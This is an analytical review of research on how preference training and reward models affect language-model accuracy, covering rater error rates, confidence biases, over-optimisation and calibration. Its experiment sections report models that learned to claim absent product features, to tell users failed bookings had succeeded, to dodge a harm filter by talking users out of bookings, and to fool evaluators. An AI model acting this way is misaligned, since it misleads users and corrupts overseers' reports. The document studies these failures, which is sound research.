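Ordinary comparisons rarely pit a correction against a persuasive falsehood, so Sharma and colleagues built a test that did. They collected 266 misconceptions and prompted a model to write deceptive paragraphs supporting each one. A preference model selected the best of 4,096 attempts. For each misconception, five crowdworkers without internet access compared the selected paragraph with one explaining why the misconception was wrong, giving 1,330 judgments in all. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

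The preference model used to train Claude 2 behaved similarly. It usually scored the explained correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the deceptive paragraph higher 45% of the time. When the correction was just a sentence such as "I don't think that's right", the deceptive paragraph scored higher 95% of the time. That figure probably reflects the value of an explanation as much as the value of truth. The test is close to a worst case because the deceptive paragraphs were the best of thousands of attempts at deceit, unlike a model's ordinary answers. It also measures whether raters can spot an error rather than whether they enjoy flattery, because the crowdworkers were judging someone else's misconception.

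### How many errors raters notice

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to score the overall quality of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and another group to mark specific errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request reduced the quality score most, while factual errors reduced it far less. Raters may not have cared much about these errors or may not have noticed them.

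In a further experiment that bears on this question, Hosking and colleagues told the models to write either cautiously or authoritatively. They again had crowdworkers look for errors, asking them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and then carefully checked a subset of the outputs themselves. The last column below divides the rate of errors the crowdworkers marked by the rate the researchers found. This gives the proportion of errors the crowdworkers noticed, if everything they marked was a real error.

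| Style | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Share noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The authoritative texts contained the most errors according to the researchers and the fewest according to the crowdworkers. The researchers checked only about 60 texts in each style, so the percentages are rough, but the pattern is hard to explain away. (The figures leave out refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% to 24%.)

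In the scoring example in the previous section, a model never gained by abstaining if raters noticed at most a quarter of its errors. These crowdworkers noticed less than a quarter except when the text was cautious. They were also looking for errors, and people who just pick the answer they like better may well check less. Specialists might do much better, and Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained annotators with suitable incentives could reduce the problem.

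### Whether ratings are stable

Training on ratings assumes that raters have preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, compared ratings that the same person gave to identical or nearly identical items. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of pairs from PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations with chatbots, and in 36% of pairs from PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave two differently worded requests for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor scores of 100 and 0.

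Leaving out the least consistent annotators in PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent ones judged requests to be more harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results rather than just adding noise. Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look consistent whether or not they have thought about it. The researchers also accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and they leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

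Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested 50 people using a technique from psychology. Participants chose which of two answers was better, then explained their choice on a page that sometimes presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. They failed to report 91% of 200 such swaps. One participant chose an answer linking the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the substituted answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

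This shows that people can readily justify a choice they didn't make, but not that their original choice was arbitrary. An ordinary project would have recorded that original choice, before any swap. The participants' 56.1% agreement with the existing HH-RLHF labels is a more direct sign of trouble, since guessing would give 50%.

Wu also measured how bad labels affect a reward model by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some training pairs. Swapping 10% of the pairs reduced the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But swapping 16% halved the average margin by which it scored the preferred answer above the rejected one. For a larger model, halving the margin took 33%. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it hardly reflects the smaller margin.

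In the reweighting formula, halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Purely random mistakes would therefore weaken training without changing its direction. Mistakes that depend on an answer's style, such as missing errors in authoritative prose, do change it, and collecting more ratings of the same kind doesn't remove them. Wu's random swaps still did some harm. With half the labels wrong, the correlation between the smaller reward model's scores and answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

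### How reward models score confidence

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, compared a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant with the datasets used to train it. Expressions of uncertainty were slightly more common in rejected texts (5.02%) than in preferred ones (4.47%), and so were expressions of certainty. So the raters didn't favor expressions of certainty, but they had a small bias against hedging. That bias may reflect differences in accuracy, because people often hedge when they know less, and the comparison didn't account for how accurate the texts were.

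The reward model's scores differed far more. Zhou and colleagues used it to score replies to questions about capital cities, where each reply was only an opening such as "I think it's". Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatically certain ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged openings implies that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time, far more often than they do in the datasets. However, reward models don't usually score openings without an answer, so this probably overstates the penalty in normal use.

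In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a confidence score to the end of complete answers and varied only that score. For example, an explanation of how to clean a car might end with "Confidence: 2" or "Confidence: 9", on a scale from 0 to 10. They tested a reward model and a DPO model, whose probabilities imply a reward. Both consistently favoured the high-confidence version, even for answers that the original dataset marked as worse. When the worse answer had high confidence and the better answer had low confidence, both models chose the worse answer much more often.

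This experiment doesn't quite isolate correctness, because a worse answer isn't necessarily a false one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, drawn from four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The five included the model Zhou and colleagues had used and the one then leading RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. Some answers were hedged with the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A sensible reward model would rank a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one.

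All five reward models instead scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was plain. Fein and colleagues also had each model choose "low", "medium" or "high" confidence for an answer. The correlation between the chosen confidence and the model's own accuracy on the question was 0.35 in the best model and practically zero in the oldest.

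The penalty for hedging was fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues averaged each reward model's activations over hedged answers, subtracted the average over unhedged ones, and removed the resulting direction from the activations before the model computed its score. The models then penalised uncertainty less, and their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%, so they could evidently rank answers well without the penalty.

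Trying to remove a bias can also create the opposite one. The oldest reward model favoured long answers, but several newer ones, trained on data meant to prevent this, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work in which a detector trained to spot answers that exploit length bias also spotted answers that exploit sycophancy, and vice versa. If the two biases are this closely linked inside a reward model, correcting only one may not work.

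### Where reward models do track correctness

The same studies give good evidence that reward models often favour the better answer. Without the added confidence scores, both models that Leng and colleagues tested were effective at separating better answers from worse ones. On most of Shapira and colleagues' prompts, correcting the user's mistake scored at least as well on average as agreeing with it.

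Fein and colleagues tested this more strictly. For each reward model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the correct option highest, then added a suggestion from the user. A perfect model would agree with every correct suggestion and no incorrect ones.

| Reward model | Agreed with wrong suggestion | Agreed with right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | over 99% |
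| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The oldest model, in the top row, agreed about equally often whether the user was right or wrong. The best newer model still accepted about a quarter of the wrong suggestions on questions it could otherwise answer, but it agreed clearly more often when the user was right. Removing a single direction didn't help here, because it also reduced agreement with right suggestions or had other drawbacks.

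The average of 70.1% on RewardBench 2 covers safety, reasoning and conversation together, so it isn't a measure of factual accuracy. These results suggest that a reward model's accuracy depends heavily on how else the answers differ. The model usually scores the correct answer higher when the answers are otherwise alike, but does so much less often when the correct answer is hedged or contradicts the user.

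### Training on truth instead of preferences

A reward model can favor left-leaning statements even when it is trained on true and false statements rather than on raters' preferences. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models using three sizes of Pythia model and four datasets of facts and falsehoods. They removed the political material they found, about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. Then they scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Left-leaning statements got the higher average reward in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and larger models usually favored them more strongly.

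In Fulay and colleagues' regression, the left-leaning advantage was more than three times as large for labour unions as for climate change, and right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty. This counts against the explanation that left-leaning statements scored higher overall because they were more accurate, for instance about climate change. Another possible explanation is that false and right-leaning statements share a stylistic feature, such as more negations. A simple model of three-word sequences, which can learn little except style, reproduced the lean on one dataset but not on the other three.

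The cause is unknown. Language models wrote the political statements, so the pairs may differ in unintended ways. Even so, a reward model trained only to prefer truth acquired preferences about matters its training data didn't cover, and anyone optimising against it would also optimise for those preferences.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model can rank ordinary answers well and still be a poor target for optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, whose judgments are expensive. They trained smaller proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

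One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other is reinforcement learning. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score closely followed

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each case. The gain from best-of-n peaks at d = a/2b, and the gain from reinforcement learning at d = exp(a/b − 1). The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. So if a were 1 and b were 0.25, the gold score would peak at d = 2, which means choosing among about 150 answers, with a gain of 1. Choosing among 10,000 would reduce the gain to 0.81, though the proxy would report its best score yet.

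This happens because the top-scoring answer is likely to be both good and overrated. Quality may account for most of its lead in a small sample, but a huge sample turns up the rare answers that the proxy badly overrates. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

Wu tested reward models trained on partly swapped labels, using them to choose among up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The gain from choosing this way, as measured by a reward model trained on unswapped labels, shrank as the share of swapped labels grew. It disappeared when half the labels were swapped, even though the score from the reward model that made the choice still rose with the number of answers.

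In both studies the better measure was itself a reward model. If it rewards confident falsehoods as the proxy does, it will count them as improvements, so curves like these may understate the loss of accuracy. Fein and colleagues avoided this problem by using mathematics questions. When their five reward models each chose among 64 answers per question, the chosen answers were correct 62.1% of the time on average, and removing length bias raised this only to 62.8%. The bias was measurable but made little difference to accuracy at this level of optimisation. Stronger optimisation could still do more damage, since d is only about 1.8 when n = 64.

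Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 4,096 answers from a model prompted to support the user's misconceptions, then used Claude 2's preference model to select among them. Selection made the answers more truthful on average, so the preference model did not favor sycophancy overall. But on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic. A selector that always preferred a truthful answer would have reduced this to about 25%. For roughly half of these misconceptions, therefore, a truthful answer was available but the preference model scored a sycophantic one higher.

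### From a biased score to a trained model

A bias in the score may not carry over to the trained model. If the starting model almost never hedges, a penalty for hedging has little effect. Other features of the answers can also outweigh a bias, and its effect depends on which prompts the developer uses. Fein and colleagues did not test whether language models pick up the biases they measured.

Sharma and colleagues measured sycophancy in some models during training and found mixed results. They tested whether a model praised a text more when the user liked it, changed its answers to fit the user's suggestions, and repeated the user's mistakes about who wrote a poem. Using Claude 2's preference model to choose the best of up to 32 answers reduced changed answers and repeated mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, biased praise and repeated mistakes increased. The model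 was already sycophantic before that stage began. In another Anthropic model, trained against a different preference model, biased praise and changed answers increased, while repeated mistakes showed no clear trend. The HH-RLHF ratings contributed to both preference models.

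## Experiments that train a model on approval and measure its accuracy

Researchers can test whether a bias in ratings carries over to a model by training one themselves and comparing it before and after. The experiments so far use fairly small open models. A second language model usually replaces the human rater, because collecting thousands of new human judgments is expensive.

### A shopping assistant rated on the spot

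Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise shoppers simulated by a larger language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. In each scenario, a shop offers three products, such as televisions, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot has a table of the features, some of which may be unspecified. The shopper has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, but can't see the table and has to ask the chatbot. After the conversation, the shopper buys a product or leaves without one, and judges the service. To make these judgments, the larger model compared pairs of conversations and picked the better one. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 of these comparisons to train two models from Meta, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion.

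In the standard version of the training, the shopper judged the service before finding out whether the product had the required feature. Ratings rose steadily while purchases got worse. Liang and colleagues scored each purchase by its "true utility". Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $800 when $500 would have been enough scores 0.625. With Llama 2, the average ended up below zero, so the shoppers would have done better to buy nothing.

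To see what the chatbots were telling people, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios and made three versions of the table. The feature that the shopper wanted was present in one version, absent in another and unspecified in the third. A language model then classified each chatbot's statement about the feature. These are the results for Llama 3:

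| Feature in the table | Claimed present, before | Claimed present, after | Matched the table, before | Matched the table, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 61.9% | 25.8% |

On average across the three versions, the chatbot's statements matched its table 71% of the time before training and 44% afterwards. Training multiplied the odds of a false claim by about 21 when the feature was unspecified and by about 16 when it was absent. Under the reweighting formula, a reward lead of about three points at β = 1 would increase the odds by roughly these factors.

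The earlier scoring example predicts this result, because these shoppers had no way of noticing an error before they gave their rating.

Training also made the chatbots palter more, which means misleading people with literally true statements. For example, a chatbot might praise an investment fund's past returns and leave out the risks. In a regression on the shoppers' results, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 points of utility before training and 0.89 afterwards, a larger loss than for unverified claims. Another language model labelled these faults, and the labels are fairly subjective. People asked to spot the same faults barely agreed with one another, although the model matched their majority verdict 70 to 90% of the time. The table's figures for false claims are more reliable, because it is much easier to tell whether a chatbot has said, for example, that a television has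 8K resolution.

### Does the chatbot still know?

A chatbot that says an absent feature is present may have become worse at reading its table, or it may read the table correctly and say something else. Liang and colleagues tried to tell these apart by also putting the question to the model in multiple-choice form. They took the probability it gave to the first token of the answer as its belief, p. They then compared p with the model's claim to the shopper, y, which is 1 if it claims the feature is present and 0 if it doesn't. Their Bullshit Index is

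1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average belief when the model makes the claim, μ₀ is the average when it doesn't, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the proportion of cases in which it makes the claim. r is the correlation between belief and claim. An index of 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely, and an index of 1 means that they are unrelated. A model that always claims the opposite of what it believes also gets an index near 0, which fits Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit.

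Suppose three chatbots have the same beliefs about four televisions but make different claims about them:

| Television | Belief that it has 8K | Chatbot 1 | Chatbot 2 | Chatbot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 0.8 | yes | yes | no |
| C | 0.3 | no | yes | no |
| D | 0.2 | no | no | yes |
| **Index** | | **0.01** | **0.34** | **1.00** |

For chatbot 2, μ₁ is 0.67, μ₀ is 0.2, σ is 0.30 and q is 0.75, so r is 0.66 and the index is 0.34.

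In Liang and colleagues' experiment, training raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The trained models claimed much more often that features were present, especially when their measured belief was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it.

The example shows a problem with calling this indifference, because chatbot 2 still answers entirely from its beliefs. It says yes whenever its belief is above 25%, while chatbot 1 requires 50%, and that difference alone raises the index by more than Liang and colleagues measured. An assistant with a lower threshold for saying yes misleads people, but its answers still track the truth. The trained Llama 3 wasn't fully indifferent either, because it claimed the feature 98% of the time when it was present and 68% when it was absent. The association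 between the table and the chatbot's statements fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after training, as measured by Cramér's V, a common measure of association between categories that runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one.

Calling the probability of a multiple-choice answer the model's "belief" may also be misleading. That probability is another output, and the model may not use the same information when it talks to a shopper. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers studying deception and sycophancy in models often read too much into behaviour, partly because their concepts are ambiguous and they run too few causal tests. Here, a causal test would involve changing the model's internal estimate and checking whether its claims to the shopper changed accordingly.

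The experiment also concerns a table the model has just been given, not facts it learned in pretraining. Liang and colleagues found that the four kinds of misleading language they labelled rose by 27 to 58% in the shop, but by only 4 to 10% on political questions and in scenarios covering 100 other assistant roles.

### Rating after the outcome is known

In another version of the shopping experiment, Liang and colleagues delayed the shopper's rating. After the purchase, a language model simulates the outcome, for example that the buyer unpacks the television and finds that it doesn't have 8K resolution. The shopper then rates the service in light of this outcome. The simulation doesn't take the conversation into account, so the chatbot can't improve the outcome by exaggerating. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). With it, ratings and true utility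 rose together during training.

They then tested two versions of Llama 3 with 200 people recruited online. Each person saw a list of products with hidden features, asked one of the two chatbots about them, and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the chatbot straight away, and again after the buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the regret rate measures how often they wanted to return it.

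| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings of the two chatbots were nearly the same, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that gave much better advice. This is probably the clearest evidence among these experiments, because the two models differ only in what the simulated rater knew, and real people then confirmed the difference. However, participants could only choose from a few set questions, the replies had been written in advance, and participants weren't spending their own money on a television.

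There is less evidence that training on immediate ratings does harm outside the shop. On a standard set of tests for hallucination, Llama 3 averaged 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight (higher is better). Its scores on a measure of sycophancy were 0.685, 0.700 and 0.667, in the same order. Liang and colleagues present these results as a sign of wider harm, but the harm is very small, and smaller than the improvement from training with hindsight.

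### Answers that mislead human judges

In the shop experiment, the trained models misled people about facts those people couldn't look up. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training also makes wrong answers harder to detect for people who have the means to check them.

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In one, a model reads a story of about 5,000 tokens, chooses between two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. In the other, it writes a Python program to solve a problem. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts about such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was whether the program passed the two easiest tests supplied with the problem. They chose this reward to imitate people, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests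 per program on average in a pilot study. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between two humans (0.63).

Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the story answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Wen and colleagues paid more for correct verdicts and didn't tell the judges which model had produced an answer. The last two columns below cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

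| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the increase in approval was mostly undeserved. The judges put in no less effort when evaluating the trained model. They used the full three minutes for the stories with both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

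The judges' comments help to explain the change. Before training, the story model often made up evidence that had nothing to do with its answer, or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, it still made up evidence, but the evidence was relevant and the model defended the same answer throughout. The trained programming model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied on running tests, and the programs tended to pass the three to five tests that a judge wrote. In one case, a program that judges believed was correct passed only 27% of the full set of tests.

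Wen and colleagues also trained models with the true answers as the reward. Those models became more accurate and misled judges far less. On the stories, the models' explanations weren't very convincing, and judges often chose "not sure".

### The failed replication

Wen and colleagues presented their experiment as a standard use of RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) began by building on its code but later disputed that description in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

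Chandna and colleagues first repeated the training on stories with the general reward model and got the same pattern, with reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But they noticed that each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, to about 98% of questions. They traced this to the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86 to 88% no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model wasn't given any of the story. So the model usually couldn't determine the right answer, the reward model couldn't identify it, and the only way to raise the reward was to argue more persuasively.

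Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, which required a newer language model that can read longer texts, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They also had the language model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

The researchers had changed several things at once, so they reran the new version with the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as reward rose, even though the model still lacked the information it needed. The small decline in the original experiment therefore also depended on the older model or its instructions.

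Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the information to study the effects of flawed supervision, and that people with little time can't check a long article either. They added that shortening texts is common in training software, and that smaller companies may not be able to afford anything else. They had also neither instructed the model to deceive people nor rewarded it for doing so.

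The reply is a reasonable defence of the reward model, since raters often judge answers without reading the source. It is less convincing about the language model, because a developer who wants a model to answer questions about stories would normally let it read them. The article also describes its setup as standard practice and doesn't mention that either model was missing most of the story, so readers couldn't take this into account.

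Wen and colleagues' control experiment offers them some support, because accuracy did improve when the researchers rewarded the true answers. If that run used the same shortened stories, the shortening didn't make learning impossible, and the flawed reward must explain part of the difference.

Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, so its results still hold for the models the judges saw. Training made those models' wrong answers more convincing to attentive people. The study can't estimate how often this happens in ordinary training, where the model and the rater usually have more information. The programming result is more reliable than the others, because the model saw the whole problem in about two thirds of cases and the reward came from running the program. But the study's code limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that judges found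 hard to read. Nobody seems to have repeated that part without the limits.

### Users who can't see what the assistant did

Developers can also collect ratings from users for free, through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chatbot. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated several rounds of training on such ratings. They started with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which had already been trained to behave safely, and used language models to play the users. Their training method uses ratings of individual answers rather than comparisons between pairs of answers.

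The scenario most relevant to accuracy involves a booking assistant. A user asks for a flight, for example, and the assistant tries to book it with a software tool, which returns an error that the user doesn't see. An assistant that reports the error tends to get a thumbs-down, and within a few rounds of training the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead acted as if it hadn't tried yet, or suggested that the trip might not be a good idea.

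Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, the filter stopped the assistant from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. This is arguably worse, because a traveller who is lied to will at least discover that the ticket is missing.

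In another scenario, users talk to the chatbot as if to a therapist, and some reward it for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. The researchers varied the proportion of users who gave such ratings. Even at 2%, the model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This would barely affect an average over all users. Scores on standard sycophancy tests often did not change after training, even when every user gave such ratings. Larger models from a different family, up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour in these scenarios.

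No real users took part, and the feedback was deliberately easy to exploit. Williams and colleagues argue that the 2% result makes these limitations matter less, because the problem can arise with only a few easily exploited users. That is a good answer for the therapy scenario, but the booking scenario doesn't require unusual users, because no user can see a failed tool call unless the developer displays it.

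### What the rater has to be able to check

Accuracy suffered in these experiments when the rater couldn't check the answer at the time of rating. The shoppers couldn't see the features, the travellers didn't know about the error, and Wen and colleagues' reward model had no access to the story. Where researchers gave the rater the missing information, most of the harm disappeared.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result on a different kind of task. A language model was trained to solve reasoning problems, and its reward depended on how an evaluator model answered questions about each solution. The evaluator didn't have the correct answers. Accuracy improved strongly at first, but with much longer training it dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to get the evaluator to approve wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator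 the correct answer on 1% of the problems prevented this collapse.

That is far less than the quarter of errors that the rater had to notice in the earlier scoring example. But that example compares finished strategies, and a small penalty during training may be enough to stop a trick from becoming established.

When raters can't tell true answers from false ones, training on their approval lowers accuracy only if they find the false answers more pleasing. If they like both equally, accuracy stays the same under the reweighting formula. This explains why accuracy fell steeply in the shopping experiment, where a shopper would much rather hear that the cheap television has 8K resolution, but stayed roughly level when the task was to answer questions about a story, where people have little reason to prefer answer A or B. The model's arguments about the story still became more persuasive.

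Raters in ordinary training can check more than the shoppers in these experiments could, but not everything. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers noticed at least some factual errors, whereas the shoppers could notice none. The size of the effects in the shop is therefore a poor guide to how much RLHF affects a general-purpose chatbot, which also learns from many questions that raters can answer.

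### Warmth without a rater

Training a model to adopt a manner that people like can also make it less accurate, even when no one rates its answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They used supervised fine-tuning, so their experiment doesn't test reward training, but it is relevant to what could happen if ratings favour a friendly tone.

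In one experiment, researchers took 3,667 exchanges from real conversations with chatbots and had each reply rewritten to be warmer while keeping the same content. They then fine-tuned five models on these warmer replies, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o, and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The warmer models made more errors on all four tasks, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between the warmer and original models was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and about 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

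Any fine-tuning might have made the models less accurate, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except for the smallest model on one test. So the models had kept their general abilities, and a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the warm models' loss of accuracy.

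The version published in *Nature*, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), has a more cautious title than the preprint. Its abstract still reports a 10 to 30 point increase in errors, well above the preprint's overall average.

Instructing two of the models to be warm, without any training, also increased their errors, though less consistently. This suggests that the models already associated warmth with agreeing with people, perhaps because the two often occur together in human writing. If so, rewarding friendliness may make a model somewhat less accurate, even if raters never prefer a false answer to a true one in the same tone.

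## Confident errors in released models

Developers of open models often publish both the base model and its post-trained version, so anyone can ask both the same questions. These comparisons cover models that people use, but they show the combined effect of every training stage between the two versions.

### Calibration before and after post-training

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, given a suitable format. A model trained with RLHF looked overconfident, but raising its temperature mostly fixed this. Temperature divides the model's token scores before they become probabilities, so raising it makes the probabilities more even. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) made the same comparison on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.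 GPT-4's expected calibration error rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards.

If one temperature setting repairs a model's calibration, post-training has exaggerated the model's confidence but preserved its ranking of which answers are more likely to be right. Correcting the confidence requires access to the probabilities, so people who only read the answers can't do it.

The pattern persists in newer models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six pairs of open models on MMLU in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They ran each post-trained model once with and once without the chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. They calculated calibration error from the probabilities of all four options, not just the one the model chose.

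| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained with chat format | Calibration error, base | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
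| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. In each family, the smaller model ended up worse calibrated than the larger one. On average, calibration error rose by 0.131 without the chat format and by another 0.027 when the format was added, so most of the increase came from changes to the models' weights.

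### Errors at 95% confidence

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their post-trained versions on open questions, which, unlike multiple-choice questions, don't show the model the right answer. They used 12,509 questions from PopQA, which includes many obscure people and works, and 9,758 from TriviaQA. A program marked an answer correct if it contained any known name for the right answer.

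Huang and colleagues measured a model's confidence in an answer by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the answer's tokens. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if this mean was at least 0.95. The last two columns below, calculated from their counts, show what share of the answers that met this threshold were wrong.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Ratio | Share wrong, base | Share wrong, post-trained |
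|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

The ratios combine two changes. The post-trained models gave two to four times as many high-confidence answers, including many more correct ones, and a much larger share of those answers was wrong. A system that accepted every answer above the confidence threshold would have worked tolerably with the base models, but with three of the post-trained models, about a quarter of the answers it accepted would have been wrong.

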